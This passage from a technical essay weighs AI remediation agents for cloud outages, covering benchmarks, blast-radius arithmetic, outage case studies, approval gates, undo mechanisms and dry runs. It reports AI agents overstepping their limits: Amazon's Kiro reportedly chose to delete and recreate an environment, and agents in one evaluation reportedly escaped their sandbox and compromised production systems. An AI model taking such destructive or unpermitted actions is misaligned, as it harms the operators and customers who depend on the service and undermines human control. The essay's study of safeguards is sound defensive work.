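| Correct diagnosis | 61.5% | 72.6% | 51.5% | 62.6% |
| Successful repair | 78.5% | 75.6% | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| Both | 54.8% | 60.7% | 39.6% | 53.7% |
| Tokens per run | 0.81 million | 1.47 million | 0.46 million | 1.71 million |

Stratus was much cheaper, with most of the cost coming from tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But Claude Code diagnosed about 11 percentage points more faults in both conditions. If custom query tools were enough to help an agent diagnose more faults, Stratus should have diagnosed more than Claude Code.

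The systems differed in much more than their tools, though. Stratus divides its work among several agents and filters monitoring data before the model sees it. The filter saves tokens but may also remove a line the model needs. Stratus can undo a failed repair and try again, which Clark and colleagues credit for its high repair rate in quiet conditions. With disturbances, it often ran out of time, which may explain much of the drop in its repair rate. Because the table compares two whole systems, it doesn't isolate the effect of the query tools.

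Small differences in the table are weak evidence because Clark and colleagues ran each problem only three times. Odmark and colleagues found that three-run estimates for single faults overstated effects about threefold. In one case, an apparent gain of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 fell to 0.09 after 20 runs and turned slightly negative after 40. SREGym's overall figures are much steadier than single-fault estimates because they average results over 90 problems, but its results for the 13 problems with new kinds of failure are less steady than its overall figures.

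A related task provides a cleaner test. After the agent raises the memory limit on `checkout`, someone has to update the shop's release file to match. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents NSync, an agent that does this for Terraform, a widely used program that sets up cloud resources from configuration files.

NSync has a general shell as well as specialised tools. One of these, `drift_report`, lists only the resources that no longer match the files and shows where the files define them. Another, `self_critique`, lists the agent's edits so far and makes it reconsider them. Neither changes the live service. Yang and colleagues removed the tools one at a time and measured how often at least one of three attempts was correct, on 61 cases from one project:

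| Version of the agent | Correct within three attempts |
|---|---|
| NSync with all its tools | 98% |
| Without notes from earlier cases | 93% |
| Without `self_critique` | 81% |
| Without `drift_report` | 60% |
| A plain agent with a shell and file editing | 57% |

Removing `drift_report` lowered NSync's score by 38 percentage points and left it barely ahead of the plain agent. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the plain one could run Terraform's own comparison command, `terraform plan`. But that command treats the outdated files as correct, so it outputs a plan to undo the change in the cloud. The output is also long, and the plain agent often lost track of useful details. It sometimes concluded that it should reverse the change it was supposed to record.

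This weakens one of Microsoft's arguments for wide tools, that models already know the standard command-line programs. Claude knew how to run `terraform plan` but still drew the wrong conclusion from its output. A custom tool that provided the right information helped far more than familiarity with the command, at least for this older model.

Across all five projects and 372 cases, NSync was correct within three attempts 97% of the time, compared with 71% for the plain agent. On a single attempt, the rates were 80% and 49%. The single-attempt rates matter more in practice, because a team that doesn't already know the right answer cannot easily tell which of three proposed edits to accept.

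The task involves no failing service, and people can inspect the agent's file edits before they take effect. Yang and colleagues also never removed the agent's shell, so they did not test a closed catalogue. Their result supports giving an agent specialised read tools alongside a shell, but it doesn't show how much worse the agent would do with only those tools.

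## How much damage can one wrong action do?

A wrong action may be a pointless restart or a deleted database, so a count of wrong actions is a poor measure of harm. It also matters how far each mistake reaches and how long it lasts. A simple formula for the expected harm of one attempted repair is

H = p · n · d

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, n is the number of services that a wrong action disrupts, and d is the length of the disruption in minutes. H is then a number of service-minutes.

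In an invented example, a runbook is wrong 10% of the time, and an agent that writes its own commands is wrong 5% of the time. The runbook can change only one service, but the agent's commands run under an account that has access to all 40 of the company's services. Every mistake takes half an hour to fix.

| | p | n | d | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 10% | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Free command, wide account | 5% | 40 | 30 | 60 |
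| Free command, account for one service | 5% | 1 | 30 | 1.5 |

The runbook is wrong twice as often as the free command but does a twentieth of the harm. The last row shows that the lower harm has little to do with runbooks themselves. When the agent's account can change only one service, free commands do half as much harm as the runbook.

The second row is pessimistic, because most wrong commands would not hit all 40 services. But suppose that nearly all of them disrupt one service and a few disrupt all 40. The free commands still do more harm than the runbook if more than about one mistake in 39 disrupts all 40. A company could watch an agent for months without seeing such a mistake, even if these mistakes account for most of the expected harm.

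The formula counts every service equally, although an hour without `checkout` costs the shop more than an hour without product recommendations. It also has no good value of d for a customer's permanently lost data.

### Approved procedures that caused large outages

Many websites and other AWS services depend on Amazon S3, a storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the S3 team was investigating slow billing on the morning of 28 February 2017. At 9:37 Pacific time, an authorised team member followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers from a billing subsystem. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended.

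Those servers supported two other subsystems. One tracked the location of every object in the region, and S3 could not read, list, store or delete anything without it. The other allocated space for new objects. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than AWS expected. S3 began to serve reads again at 12:26 p.m., almost three hours after the command, and was back to normal at 1:54 p.m. The outage also disrupted launches of new virtual machines and several other AWS services in the region. For the first two hours AWS could not update its status page, because the program for editing it relied on S3.

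The playbook was established, the person had permission to use it, and removing servers was routine, but the tool had no limit on how much capacity it would remove or how fast. AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. Because the minimum applies to the capacity that would remain, it blocks a bad input whether an engineer or a language model supplied it.

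A mistake at Atlassian, the company behind Jira and Confluence, took much longer to repair. In April 2022 its engineers used an existing script to delete an old app from customers' sites, but the team that requested the deletion had supplied identifiers for the entire sites instead of the app (Atlassian, 2022). The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and didn't warn whether it was about to delete an app or a whole site.

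Atlassian had several safeguards, and the error passed all of them:

- Colleagues reviewed the script, but they looked at which interface it called and how, and did not check the identifiers.
- Engineers tested it in a staging environment, where the wrong identifiers did not exist and so could not cause trouble.
- They ran it on 30 live sites first. This worked, because those 30 identifiers dated from before the mix-up and were correct.
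- Monitoring raised no alarm, since the sites disappeared through a standard workflow.

The next run deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Atlassian had backups and knew how to restore one site but had no automated way to restore hundreds, so some customers waited up to 14 days. In terms of data, the deletion was almost entirely reversible, since no customer lost more than five minutes' worth.

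In both cases people chose the right procedure and gave it a wrong value. A remediation agent that fills in a runbook's parameters can make the same mistake. At Atlassian, a stricter schema that accepted only app identifiers would have rejected all 883 requests. S3 needed a check on remaining capacity, because the right number of servers to remove depends on how many are running.

### A coding agent with its operator's permissions

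The best-known case of an AI agent disrupting a cloud service involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro opted to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system customers use to examine their AWS costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Kiro was not a remediation agent, and the published accounts don't describe an incident-response system.

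Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, so the task sounds close to incident repair, even though the tool was built for writing code.

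Amazon disputes much of this. In its reply, it attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The reply gives no duration and does not mention the deletion.

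The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Yet the newspaper quotes the company as saying that both incidents were user error and that the Q Developer incident did not affect a customer-facing service. The two statements are consistent if Amazon's denial covers only services that customers use.

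A role with fewer permissions would have stopped the deletion whether the agent or the engineer decided on it, so the question of blame matters less for the harm than either side suggests. The damage was limited in reach because AWS divides its cloud into separate services and regions. If the report is right that the disruption lasted 13 hours, it lasted that long because rebuilding something after deleting it is slow. Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production.

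### Limits that work with either design

A cap on scope directly limits how much one action can affect. In a runbook, the author can write the cap into the code, as AWS did with its minimum capacity. Freely generated commands need a cap that the agent can't change, such as role permissions or a rule in the cluster that checks each change.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) offers a little evidence that such caps matter more than the interface. In its pilot, agents used interfaces at different levels of abstraction to configure a network shared by several customers. Higher-level interfaces made the agents more reliable and cheaper to run, but did not change the rate of collateral damage, because the network kept each customer's routes separate and the agents tended to give up on a task rather than disrupt another customer. With 20 runs per level on the ordinary task and only four under faults, the pilot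 was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large difference.

A small program can also check each plan before execution. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) limits its agent to seven typed operations, and a control program checks each plan's scope and whether it conflicts with other work. If the program rejects a plan, it reports which limit the plan broke, and the agent can revise the plan, with a maximum of three attempts in all. This feedback helps the agent find an acceptable repair, but it could also teach the agent to propose the widest change the limits allow.

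An agent limited to changing one service per call can still change 40 services in 40 calls, so it also needs a rate limit. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute, and engineers took 75 minutes from its start to connect a customer's complaint with the script. At one site a minute, the script would have deleted about 75 sites by then instead of 883. The complaint might have come later with fewer customers affected, so the actual reduction would be somewhat smaller. The full job would have taken almost 15 hours, which is acceptable for a clean-up but far too slow for many repairs. A remediation agent's rate limit therefore has to be loose enough to let it move traffic quickly.

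Staged execution applies a change to a small part of the system, waits, checks the result, and only then continues. In the invented example, suppose the free command with the wide account first changes two of the 40 services. A check then catches 80% of wrong commands, and the agent reverses them after ten minutes. Each of those causes 20 service-minutes of harm, while each of the other 20% still causes roughly 1,200. Average harm per wrong command therefore falls from 1,200 service-minutes to 256, and expected harm per attempt falls from 60 to about 13.

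Nearly all of the remaining harm comes from mistakes that the check misses, so the value of staging depends on whether the first stage resembles the rest. Atlassian's first stage differed from the rest because its 30 identifiers came from a different list. At the online shop, the faulty release of `checkout` would have passed any trial that ended before the evening traffic arrived.

A trial in a replica moves the first stage out of production, so a wrong action there harms nobody. But a replica never fully matches production. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the difference between a test environment and the real world the "model gap". They argue that nobody can certify that this gap is closed in a changing system, because test designers include only the conditions they consider relevant, and conditions that held last year may no longer hold.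 One of their examples is a test that replaces an external service with a stand-in that ignores the real service's rate limits.

The replica also has to be isolated. Krentsel and colleagues write that in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and compromised production systems elsewhere.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for network incidents at Microsoft Azure that combines several of these limits. Its agents may act only on assigned devices, at a limited rate, and on a limited number of devices at once. Before each action, the system checks which services and customers would be affected if the action failed, whether there is enough spare equipment, and whether other work in progress would make matters worse. If the risk exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the action and calls a person. It saves each device's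 configuration before changing it and restores that configuration if health checks fail. An agent that fails too often on one category of incident loses some authority for that category.

Malik reports that fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, that none of those repairs affected customers, and that no autonomous action exceeded its predicted blast radius. The paper does not give the number of actions, so these claims are hard to weigh. Even 300 actions without harm would be compatible with a true rate of about one harmful action in 100.

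### GuardedAct's simulated trial

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, put a replica and a numerical gate between the language model and the live service. Their system, GuardedAct, takes a diagnosis and prompts the model for a ranked list of repairs. Each repair must be a restart, a drain, a traffic shift, a limit on the rate of requests, or a configuration rollback.

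GuardedAct then tries each candidate in a "digital twin". This consists of simple stand-ins for the services, connected in the same way as the real ones, which replay the last five minutes of measurements. The simulation follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest 1% of requests take at least 50% longer than before (measured at the 99th percentile), or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The estimated blast radius of action a is

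B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

where the sum covers services within three steps of the target, w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated time for which it was degraded. A second formula combines this with how easily the action can be reversed:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / Bmax) · (1 − r(a))

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidates for the current incident. The reversibility score r(a) is fixed for each type of action, at 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for rate limiting, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for a drain and 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct executes the action by itself if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise refers it to a person.

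Cai and colleagues tested this on a social-network application with 30 pods. They injected five kinds of fault, 100 times each, and compared GuardedAct with three alternatives. One was a hand-written runbook that maps each fault to a fixed action. The other two used the same language model. One of these executed any repair the model generated, and the other allowed only the five repair types but didn't simulate them first.

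| | Direct model | Fixed runbook | Five action types | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollback after a failed check | 55.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |

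The first and third columns are close to a direct comparison of free and closed actions, since both used the same model on the same faults. With the closed list, the model recovered more often and caused a little over half as much collateral damage. But the list's five action types suit these five faults well, and the paper gives little detail about what the unrestricted model executed. The fixed runbook still degraded almost a fifth of the healthy services, so choosing an action in advance did not guarantee that its effects were contained.

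GuardedAct's own figures need more caution. It sent 35% of actions to people and reports 87.4% recovery, which probably includes incidents in which a person approved the action or took over. Yet the mean recovery time is 61 seconds, hardly enough for a real engineer to respond. The results also contain a contradiction. Recovery rose from 65% to 94% when Cai and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3, which lets more actions through, but fell by 14 to 20 points when they removed the gate entirely. The paper attributes the fall to unchecked harmful actions, but does not explain why a very loose gate would avoid it.

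The formula measures each blast radius relative to the worst candidate on the list, so an action's score depends on what else the model suggests. If the worst candidate has a blast radius of 5, a restart with a blast radius of 4 scores 0.28 and goes to a person. If the model adds a candidate with a blast radius of 10, the same restart scores 0.64 and runs unattended. A configuration rollback never scores below 0.90, so it always runs, however many services it would disrupt. A fixed ceiling on blast radius would avoid both problems.

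### Deciding whether to act at all

GuardedAct combines reach and reversibility into one score. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores them separately. In its example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might both have a 70% chance of ending an incident, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98. An agent that considers only the chance of success would rate the two actions equally.

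The system estimates three risks for each action it considers: how many services the action is likely to disturb, how likely a rollback is to fail or take too long, and how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome. It rejects an action if any risk exceeds its limit, so a high chance of success cannot make up for an irreversible step. It can also wait for more evidence, do nothing, or call a person. It is trained to achieve the best repair record it can while keeping false remediations (actions that fail or make things worse) under a limit set by the operator.

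In one simulated incident, a network fault cut off a payment service. The runbook called for restarting the service, which might have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. Dai and colleagues' system scored the restart's irreversibility at 0.59, above the limit of 0.55 for that situation, so it drained connections instead. The incident ended in 52 seconds.

The main test used Train Ticket, a demonstration application with 41 services, and 11 kinds of injected fault. Dai and colleagues tried actions in isolated replicas and recorded 8,320 decisions, made by a simulated operator. These are some of the results:

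| | Success | False remediation | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook for each fault type | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Full system without its risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| Full system with a fixed rule for calling people | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

Dai and colleagues emphasise that the full system's false remediation rate is 39% lower than the runbook's, but most of that difference could come from acting less often. If the rates are shares of all incidents, as the table suggests, handing a random 36.5% of incidents to people would cut the runbook's rate to about 11.6%, almost as low as the full system's. Success also counts incidents that people resolved, so the gain of 2.5 points is modest for a system that asked for help in more than a third of cases.

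The full system compares more favourably when all the systems escalate equally often. When about 34% of decisions went to people, its false-remediation rate was 11.4%, against 13.8% to 14.8% for the alternatives. This suggests that it is better than the other trained systems at choosing which cases to hand over. The comparison did not include the runbook or the plain language model.

The system also exceeded the operator's budget for false remediations. The rate was 11.2% with a budget of 10% and 7.8% with a budget of 5%. Dai and colleagues allow for such errors in their analysis and do not claim a formal guarantee.

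Their system chooses from 12 fixed actions that have no adjustable values, such as the number of pods or the version to restore. It so couldn't have caught the S3 mistake, where the action was right but one input was wrong. GuardedAct could catch such a mistake only if its simulation used the actual input.

### Undo in Stratus

An agent can also reduce d by reversing a bad change quickly. Stratus, one of the agents tested in SREGym, does this with a method from databases. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls the agent's rule transactional non-regression, and *POLAR* (2026), a paper about preventing risky tool calls, summarises the mechanism. Stratus groups its write commands into transactions of limited size, records a checkpoint before each one, and keeps the executed actions on a stack. At the end of a transaction, it measures the incident's severity. If the severity has increased,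 an "undo agent" reverses the actions, starting with the latest.

Suppose 12% of payments are failing and Stratus misdiagnoses the `checkout` incident as a lack of capacity. It scales `checkout` from 12 pods to 20, then raises the number of database connections each pod may open. The database runs out of connections, and failures rise to 18%. Stratus restores the connection setting, then the number of pods, and begins its next attempt from the state it found the service in.

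Without undo, the second attempt would start with an overloaded database as well as a wrong memory limit, and the agent would have trouble telling the original fault from the one it had caused. When Stratus misdiagnosed a fault in SREGym, it made nearly three failed repairs before each successful one, and the failed ones need cleaning up. The benchmark does not measure the effect of undo separately, though. Under the rule, Stratus could also undo a correct repair if a brief, unrelated problem elsewhere raised the severity just afterward.

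The rule also acts only after the damage has begun, and undoing a change does not recover the payments that failed before the undo. The rule protects only what the severity measure includes. If the measure tracks only failed payments, a repair that restores payments by deleting the search index would pass.

*POLAR* also criticises Stratus and similar systems because they work out how to undo an action from the record of what they did, so nobody can inspect the undo steps before the action runs. A runbook can include its undo steps from the start, and reviewers can approve them along with the action. An agent that writes its own commands would have to write the undo command before acting, and somebody would have to check both.

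### Actions that cannot be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a system exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every command may satisfy only the first condition.

When exact restoration is impossible, an operator may be able to compensate. A refund makes up for a mistaken charge, but the customer has still seen the charge and may have missed a rent payment because of it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible when no compensation exists or when it would cost too much. Here is how this applies to the shop:

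| Action | What the shop can get back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the memory limit | The old limit | A second rollout |
| Restart `checkout` | Running pods | Payments that were in progress, and anything held only in memory |
| Delete the orders database | The last backup, if there is one | Missing orders since the backup, and the time to restore |
| Copy the payment provider's key into a public ticket | Safety, by replacing the key | Whatever someone did with the key before then |
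| Email all customers about a suspected breach | Nothing | The email |

The damage in the fourth row can start with a command that only reads data, but once the agent has put the key where outsiders can see it, restoring a backup doesn't undo the exposure.

Restoring a saved copy can itself do damage. Suppose the agent edits a configuration file, an engineer then corrects another line, and the agent later restores its saved copy of the whole file. The restore removes the engineer's correction along with the agent's change. When Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with small text files, restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A merge that reversed only the agent's change preserved later work in a separate paragraph and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. An undo step should therefore check whether anything has changed since the original action, and stop if it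 has.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call through MCP by how hard their actions are to undo. They rated 333 as read-only and put 115 of the other 203, or 57%, in the class that is hardest to undo. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance, and the tools cover much more than cloud operations. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He reached a decision on 148 and agreed with the draft on only 75, rating most of the others harder to undo than the draft had. Since the review changed about half the labels, an agent should not judge reversibility by itself in the middle of an incident. Their classifier treats any tool it does not recognise as irreversible, which is a sensible default.

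Few agents could repair the damage from a wrong action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, finds that rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments and deletions is even rarer.

Operators can sometimes change the system so that a dangerous action becomes reversible. After its outage, Atlassian promised "soft deletes" everywhere, which mark or hide data first and remove it later. In November 2022 Atlassian announced that it would delay the deletion of any site, and reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete. Such a delay protects equally well against a wrong identifier in a runbook and a wrong command that an agent generates freely. But the retained data takes up storage, so operators can't use a delay when they need to free space on a full disk immediately.

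## Can an action be tested and reviewed before it runs?

Operators can test a fixed set of runbooks almost completely, but they can test only a sample of the commands an agent might write. Testing can't establish whether an action suits a particular incident, so a person or a program still has to judge each proposal. People seem to judge proposals poorly when an agent asks for approval too often.

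### Testing a finite set of actions

Suppose the online shop has grown to 150 services and has eight runbooks in its catalogue, each taking only a service name. The agent can make 8 × 150 = 1,200 different calls. A program can list them all, and the shop can block those that make no sense, such as restarting a database that has no standby.

The shop can test each runbook once per class of service instead of testing every call. If its services fall into five classes, and those within a class start, stop and store data in the same way, 40 tests cover every combination of runbook and class. Each test breaks a service of that class in a test cluster, runs the runbook, and checks that the service recovers without harm to neighbouring services. Grouping services into classes takes judgement, though, and a service that differs from the rest of its class needs its own tests.

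The number of cases to test grows quickly once the agent can make several calls in sequence. The 40 combinations form 1,600 ordered pairs, which a patient team could test, but 64,000 sequences of three.

A program can check longer sequences against rules instead. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) did this for 200 past incidents from a security team in the financial sector. Two language models wrote the response plans, using only five actions. One rule requires collecting evidence before restoring a machine, because doing so may destroy the evidence. If a plan restores a machine without collecting evidence, the program adds that step. Under another rule, the program removes any restoration that lacks an approval.

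The program removed 466 actions that were in the catalogue but lacked approval. This count overstates the problem, because the models could only propose actions and a reviewer might have approved many of them. None of the 200 incidents triggered the ordering rule, so the study shows little about how often models put steps in a harmful order.

Nobody can list every command an agent might write. An agent can raise the memory limit on `checkout` with `kubectl set resources`, with `kubectl patch`, or with a script that calls the Kubernetes API, and each has many variants. The shop can test commands from past incidents, but the agent may write a new one for the next incident.

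Checking the text of a new command or file catches only some errors. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) warns that a correctly written infrastructure file can pass such checks and still fail to deploy, for instance because it names an outdated machine image. Its remedy is to deploy each generated file for real and return any errors to the model, which is practical in a test account but slow during an outage.

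### What testing leaves uncertain

A well-tested runbook can still fail if the service is in a state the tests did not cover. Suppose a clean-up job has deleted the stored program for revision 41 of `checkout`. Kubernetes still lists the revision, so every precondition of `roll_back_release` passes, but the new pods cannot download their program. The rollout stalls, and payments keep failing until the runbook's ten-minute limit expires. A trial in a replica would also miss this unless the clean-up job had run there.

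The model's choice of runbook is also uncertain and can change between runs on the same evidence. Most measurements of this variation come from outside cloud operations. Bilal and colleagues call such findings "transferred evidence" and warn against treating them as confirmed in operations.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which question-answering agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs of the same task. Inconsistent agents were more likely to fail. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test with office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

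Such variation matters even when the average is good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. A team could assign the first agent the incidents it handles well and give the rest to people, but it would never know which incidents were safe to give the second.

A team therefore has to repeat its tests of the model's choice. If an agent chooses wrongly with probability q, the chance that n runs reveal at least one error is

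1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in one run out of ten, and 299 runs for an error that occurs in one out of 100. Covering all 40 combinations of runbook and class would take 1,160 or 11,960 runs, respectively. These runs can use saved logs and metrics from past incidents, so they use only model time and the team doesn't have to break a real service each time.

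### Scoring by exact match

Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that a language model grades the investigation, while ordinary code checks whether the final mitigation exactly matches the reference answer.

Google reports the results as precision and recall. In an invented example with 100 incidents and one reference mitigation for each, an agent proposes a mitigation in 60 cases, and 54 of those match the reference. Its precision is 54/60, or 90%, and its recall is 54/100, or 54%. Precision matters most if a team plans to let the agent act alone, because each wrong proposal would become a wrong change to a live service.

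Calls to a catalogue are easy to score by exact matching, because two calls are the same if they have the same name and values. But two kubectl commands can differ in almost every character and still do the same thing, so a fair scorer would have to compare the deployments they produce.

Exact matching can also mark a good repair as wrong. If the engineer ended the `checkout` incident with a rollback, an agent that restored the memory limit would get no credit, even though its repair worked and kept the new code.

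The reference answers may also contain errors. When an engineer declares an incident over, Google's software suggests what the mitigation was, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves work, but an engineer who accepts a wrong suggestion out of habit adds a wrong answer to the data that Google uses to grade its agents.

### Reviewing a procedure and reviewing a command

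Reviewers can study a runbook when no incident is under way, ask the database team about it, and test it. If they spend two hours and the agent then uses the runbook 100 times, the review takes just over a minute per use. But a mistake they miss could affect all 100 incidents.

A newly written command gets whatever attention the on-call engineer can spare while payments are failing. Even with a runbook, the engineer may have to approve the agent's choice and its parameter values, since the earlier review covered only the procedure. These are two possible proposals for the checkout incident:

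```
roll_back_release(namespace=shop, deployment=checkout,
                  to_revision=41, incident_id=INC-204417)

kubectl set resources deployment/checkout --namespace=shop \
  -c=checkout --limits=memory=512Mi
```

To judge them, the engineer needs to know the following:

| | Runbook call | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Revision 42 caused the failures, in whatever way | The lower memory limit caused the failures |
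| What changes | The rollback also removes the new code, which may include a security fix | The command keeps the new code but replaces every pod |
| Value | Revision 41 worked under evening traffic | 512 MiB is enough for the new code under evening traffic |
| Capacity | The cluster has room for extra pods during the rollout | The cluster has room for extra pods, which may each reserve twice as much memory as now |
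| Afterwards | The runbook checks readiness and failed requests | Someone has to check that payments recover, and know how to reverse the change |

The engineer must know what the runbook contains to judge the runbook call. They can't tell from the name `roll_back_release` that the new code will disappear, and a colleague may have edited the steps since they last read them. An approval screen should therefore show the runbook's name, its version and the finished command.

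A literal command usually shows the engineer what operation will run, but not its consequences. An engineer who knows kubectl will see that `kubectl drain node-7` clears the ordinary pods off one machine, but can't tell from the command whether that machine is running one `checkout` pod or five. `kubectl apply -f fix.yaml` doesn't even show the operation, because the change is in the file.

### Dry runs and diffs

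A dry run reduces guesswork by predicting an action's effect before it runs. Google requires every system that agents use to offer one, so that the prediction is available to the agent, the safety software and human reviewers (Papapanagiotou et al.).

kubectl has two kinds. With `--dry-run=client`, kubectl prepares the change on the user's own machine and never submits it to the cluster's checks. With `--dry-run=server`, the cluster processes the request almost normally. It fills in default values, merges the change into the existing object, and applies its policies, but does not save the result. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for this feature, kept the client version as the meaning of a bare `--dry-run`, for compatibility with older scripts. An agent that leaves out the word "server" may therefore get the weaker check.

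Processing the request on the server matters because the stored object can differ from what the command's author expected. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) names unexpected defaults, add-on programs that alter requests, and merges that reorder lists. It also introduces `kubectl diff`, which compares the object in the cluster with the result of a server-side dry run. For the command that restores the memory limit, the main lines would be:

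```
   resources:
     limits:
-      memory: 256Mi
+      memory: 512Mi
```

A reviewer can check this in seconds. The same comparison would have exposed the mistaken second rollback of `checkout` by showing the limit falling from 512 to 256 MiB. It works equally well for a runbook and a command the agent wrote itself.

Kubernetes rejects a dry run if the cluster checks requests with an add-on program that has not declared that it can handle dry runs safely. An agent's control software should treat the rejection as a missing preview and call a person. It should not conclude that the change is faulty or run it without a preview.

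*Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from the documentation for Knative, a system that runs applications on Kubernetes, also explains that during a server-side dry run no pods start, controllers do not react, and nothing contacts external systems. A dry run of the rollback to revision 41 would therefore succeed even though the program for that revision no longer exists. A dry run also cannot show that 512 MiB is too little for tonight's traffic, because it puts no load on the service.

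Controllers can even reverse the change afterwards. Suppose the agent scales `checkout` from 12 pods to 20, and the diff shows this correctly. A minute later, an autoscaler, a controller that sets the number of pods based on processor use, may reduce the count to 12 again. The autoscaler would be working as designed, because pods that keep running out of memory can still have idle processors.

For cloud resources outside the cluster, Terraform offers a similar preview. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the configuration files, and lists the actions that would make them match. The plan shows whether Terraform would update a resource or destroy it and create a new one, which a reviewer might not guess from a one-line edit. Engineers can save a plan and apply it later, so the approved version is the one that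 runs.

An agent can produce a wrong plan if it uses the option `-refresh=false`, which makes planning faster by skipping the check of the current state. A saved plan file also contains any passwords in readable form, so an agent that attaches it to a ticket for approval may leak them.

A preview also becomes outdated if someone changes the system after it is generated, so HashiCorp advises people to check the final plan again before applying it. For a Kubernetes object, the control software can include the object's version number in the approved request. Kubernetes then rejects the request if the object has changed since, and the agent has to produce a new diff.

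### Analysing and explaining commands

Many shell commands have no dry run, so a reviewer has only the text to go on. A program can help by splitting a command into its operation, target and values, then looking up the target's current state. For example, if 12 pods are running, it can show the reviewer that `kubectl scale deployment/checkout --replicas=8` would remove four.

This fails when the shell fills in part of the command at the last moment:

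```
kubectl delete pod $(cat /tmp/stuck-pods) --namespace=shop
```

If a command reads pod names from a file, the file might list two pods or all 12, and its contents could change between approval and execution. The control software can refuse such commands and require the agent to write the names in the command itself. Longer scripts are harder to check because no program can determine what every script will do.

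Language models can explain a command in ordinary words. In *RACONTEUR*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to do this for security analysts, who might want help telling similar-looking commands apart. In the paper's opening example, two such commands both open a network connection, but one checks whether a server is healthy and the other gives an attacker control of the machine.

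Raconteur explains each part of a command, summarises the whole command, and matches it to a public catalogue of attack techniques. For a company's private commands, it first looks up their documentation. During training, Deng and colleagues replaced some command names with random strings so that the model would learn to rely on the documentation instead of what it had learned about a public command with the same name. The same approach would also suit reviewers of a remediation agent's commands, since many companies have their own operations scripts.

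Deng and colleagues then gave the explanations to another model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to judge whether each command was malicious. It was right 81.8% of the time with Raconteur's explanations and 70.8% with GPT-4's. But it still missed about a fifth of the malicious commands, and all these models are now old.

In the same study, 52 computer science students rated explanations and generally preferred Raconteur's. They liked detailed, well-formatted answers and clear warnings. The ratings measure how helpful an explanation seems, not whether it leads to a better decision, so a neat but wrong explanation might also rate highly. The study is also about malicious commands, whereas most bad repairs are honest mistakes. A perfect explanation of the second `checkout` rollback would say that it restores the previous revision, but the reviewer would still have to know that the previous revision was the faulty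 one.

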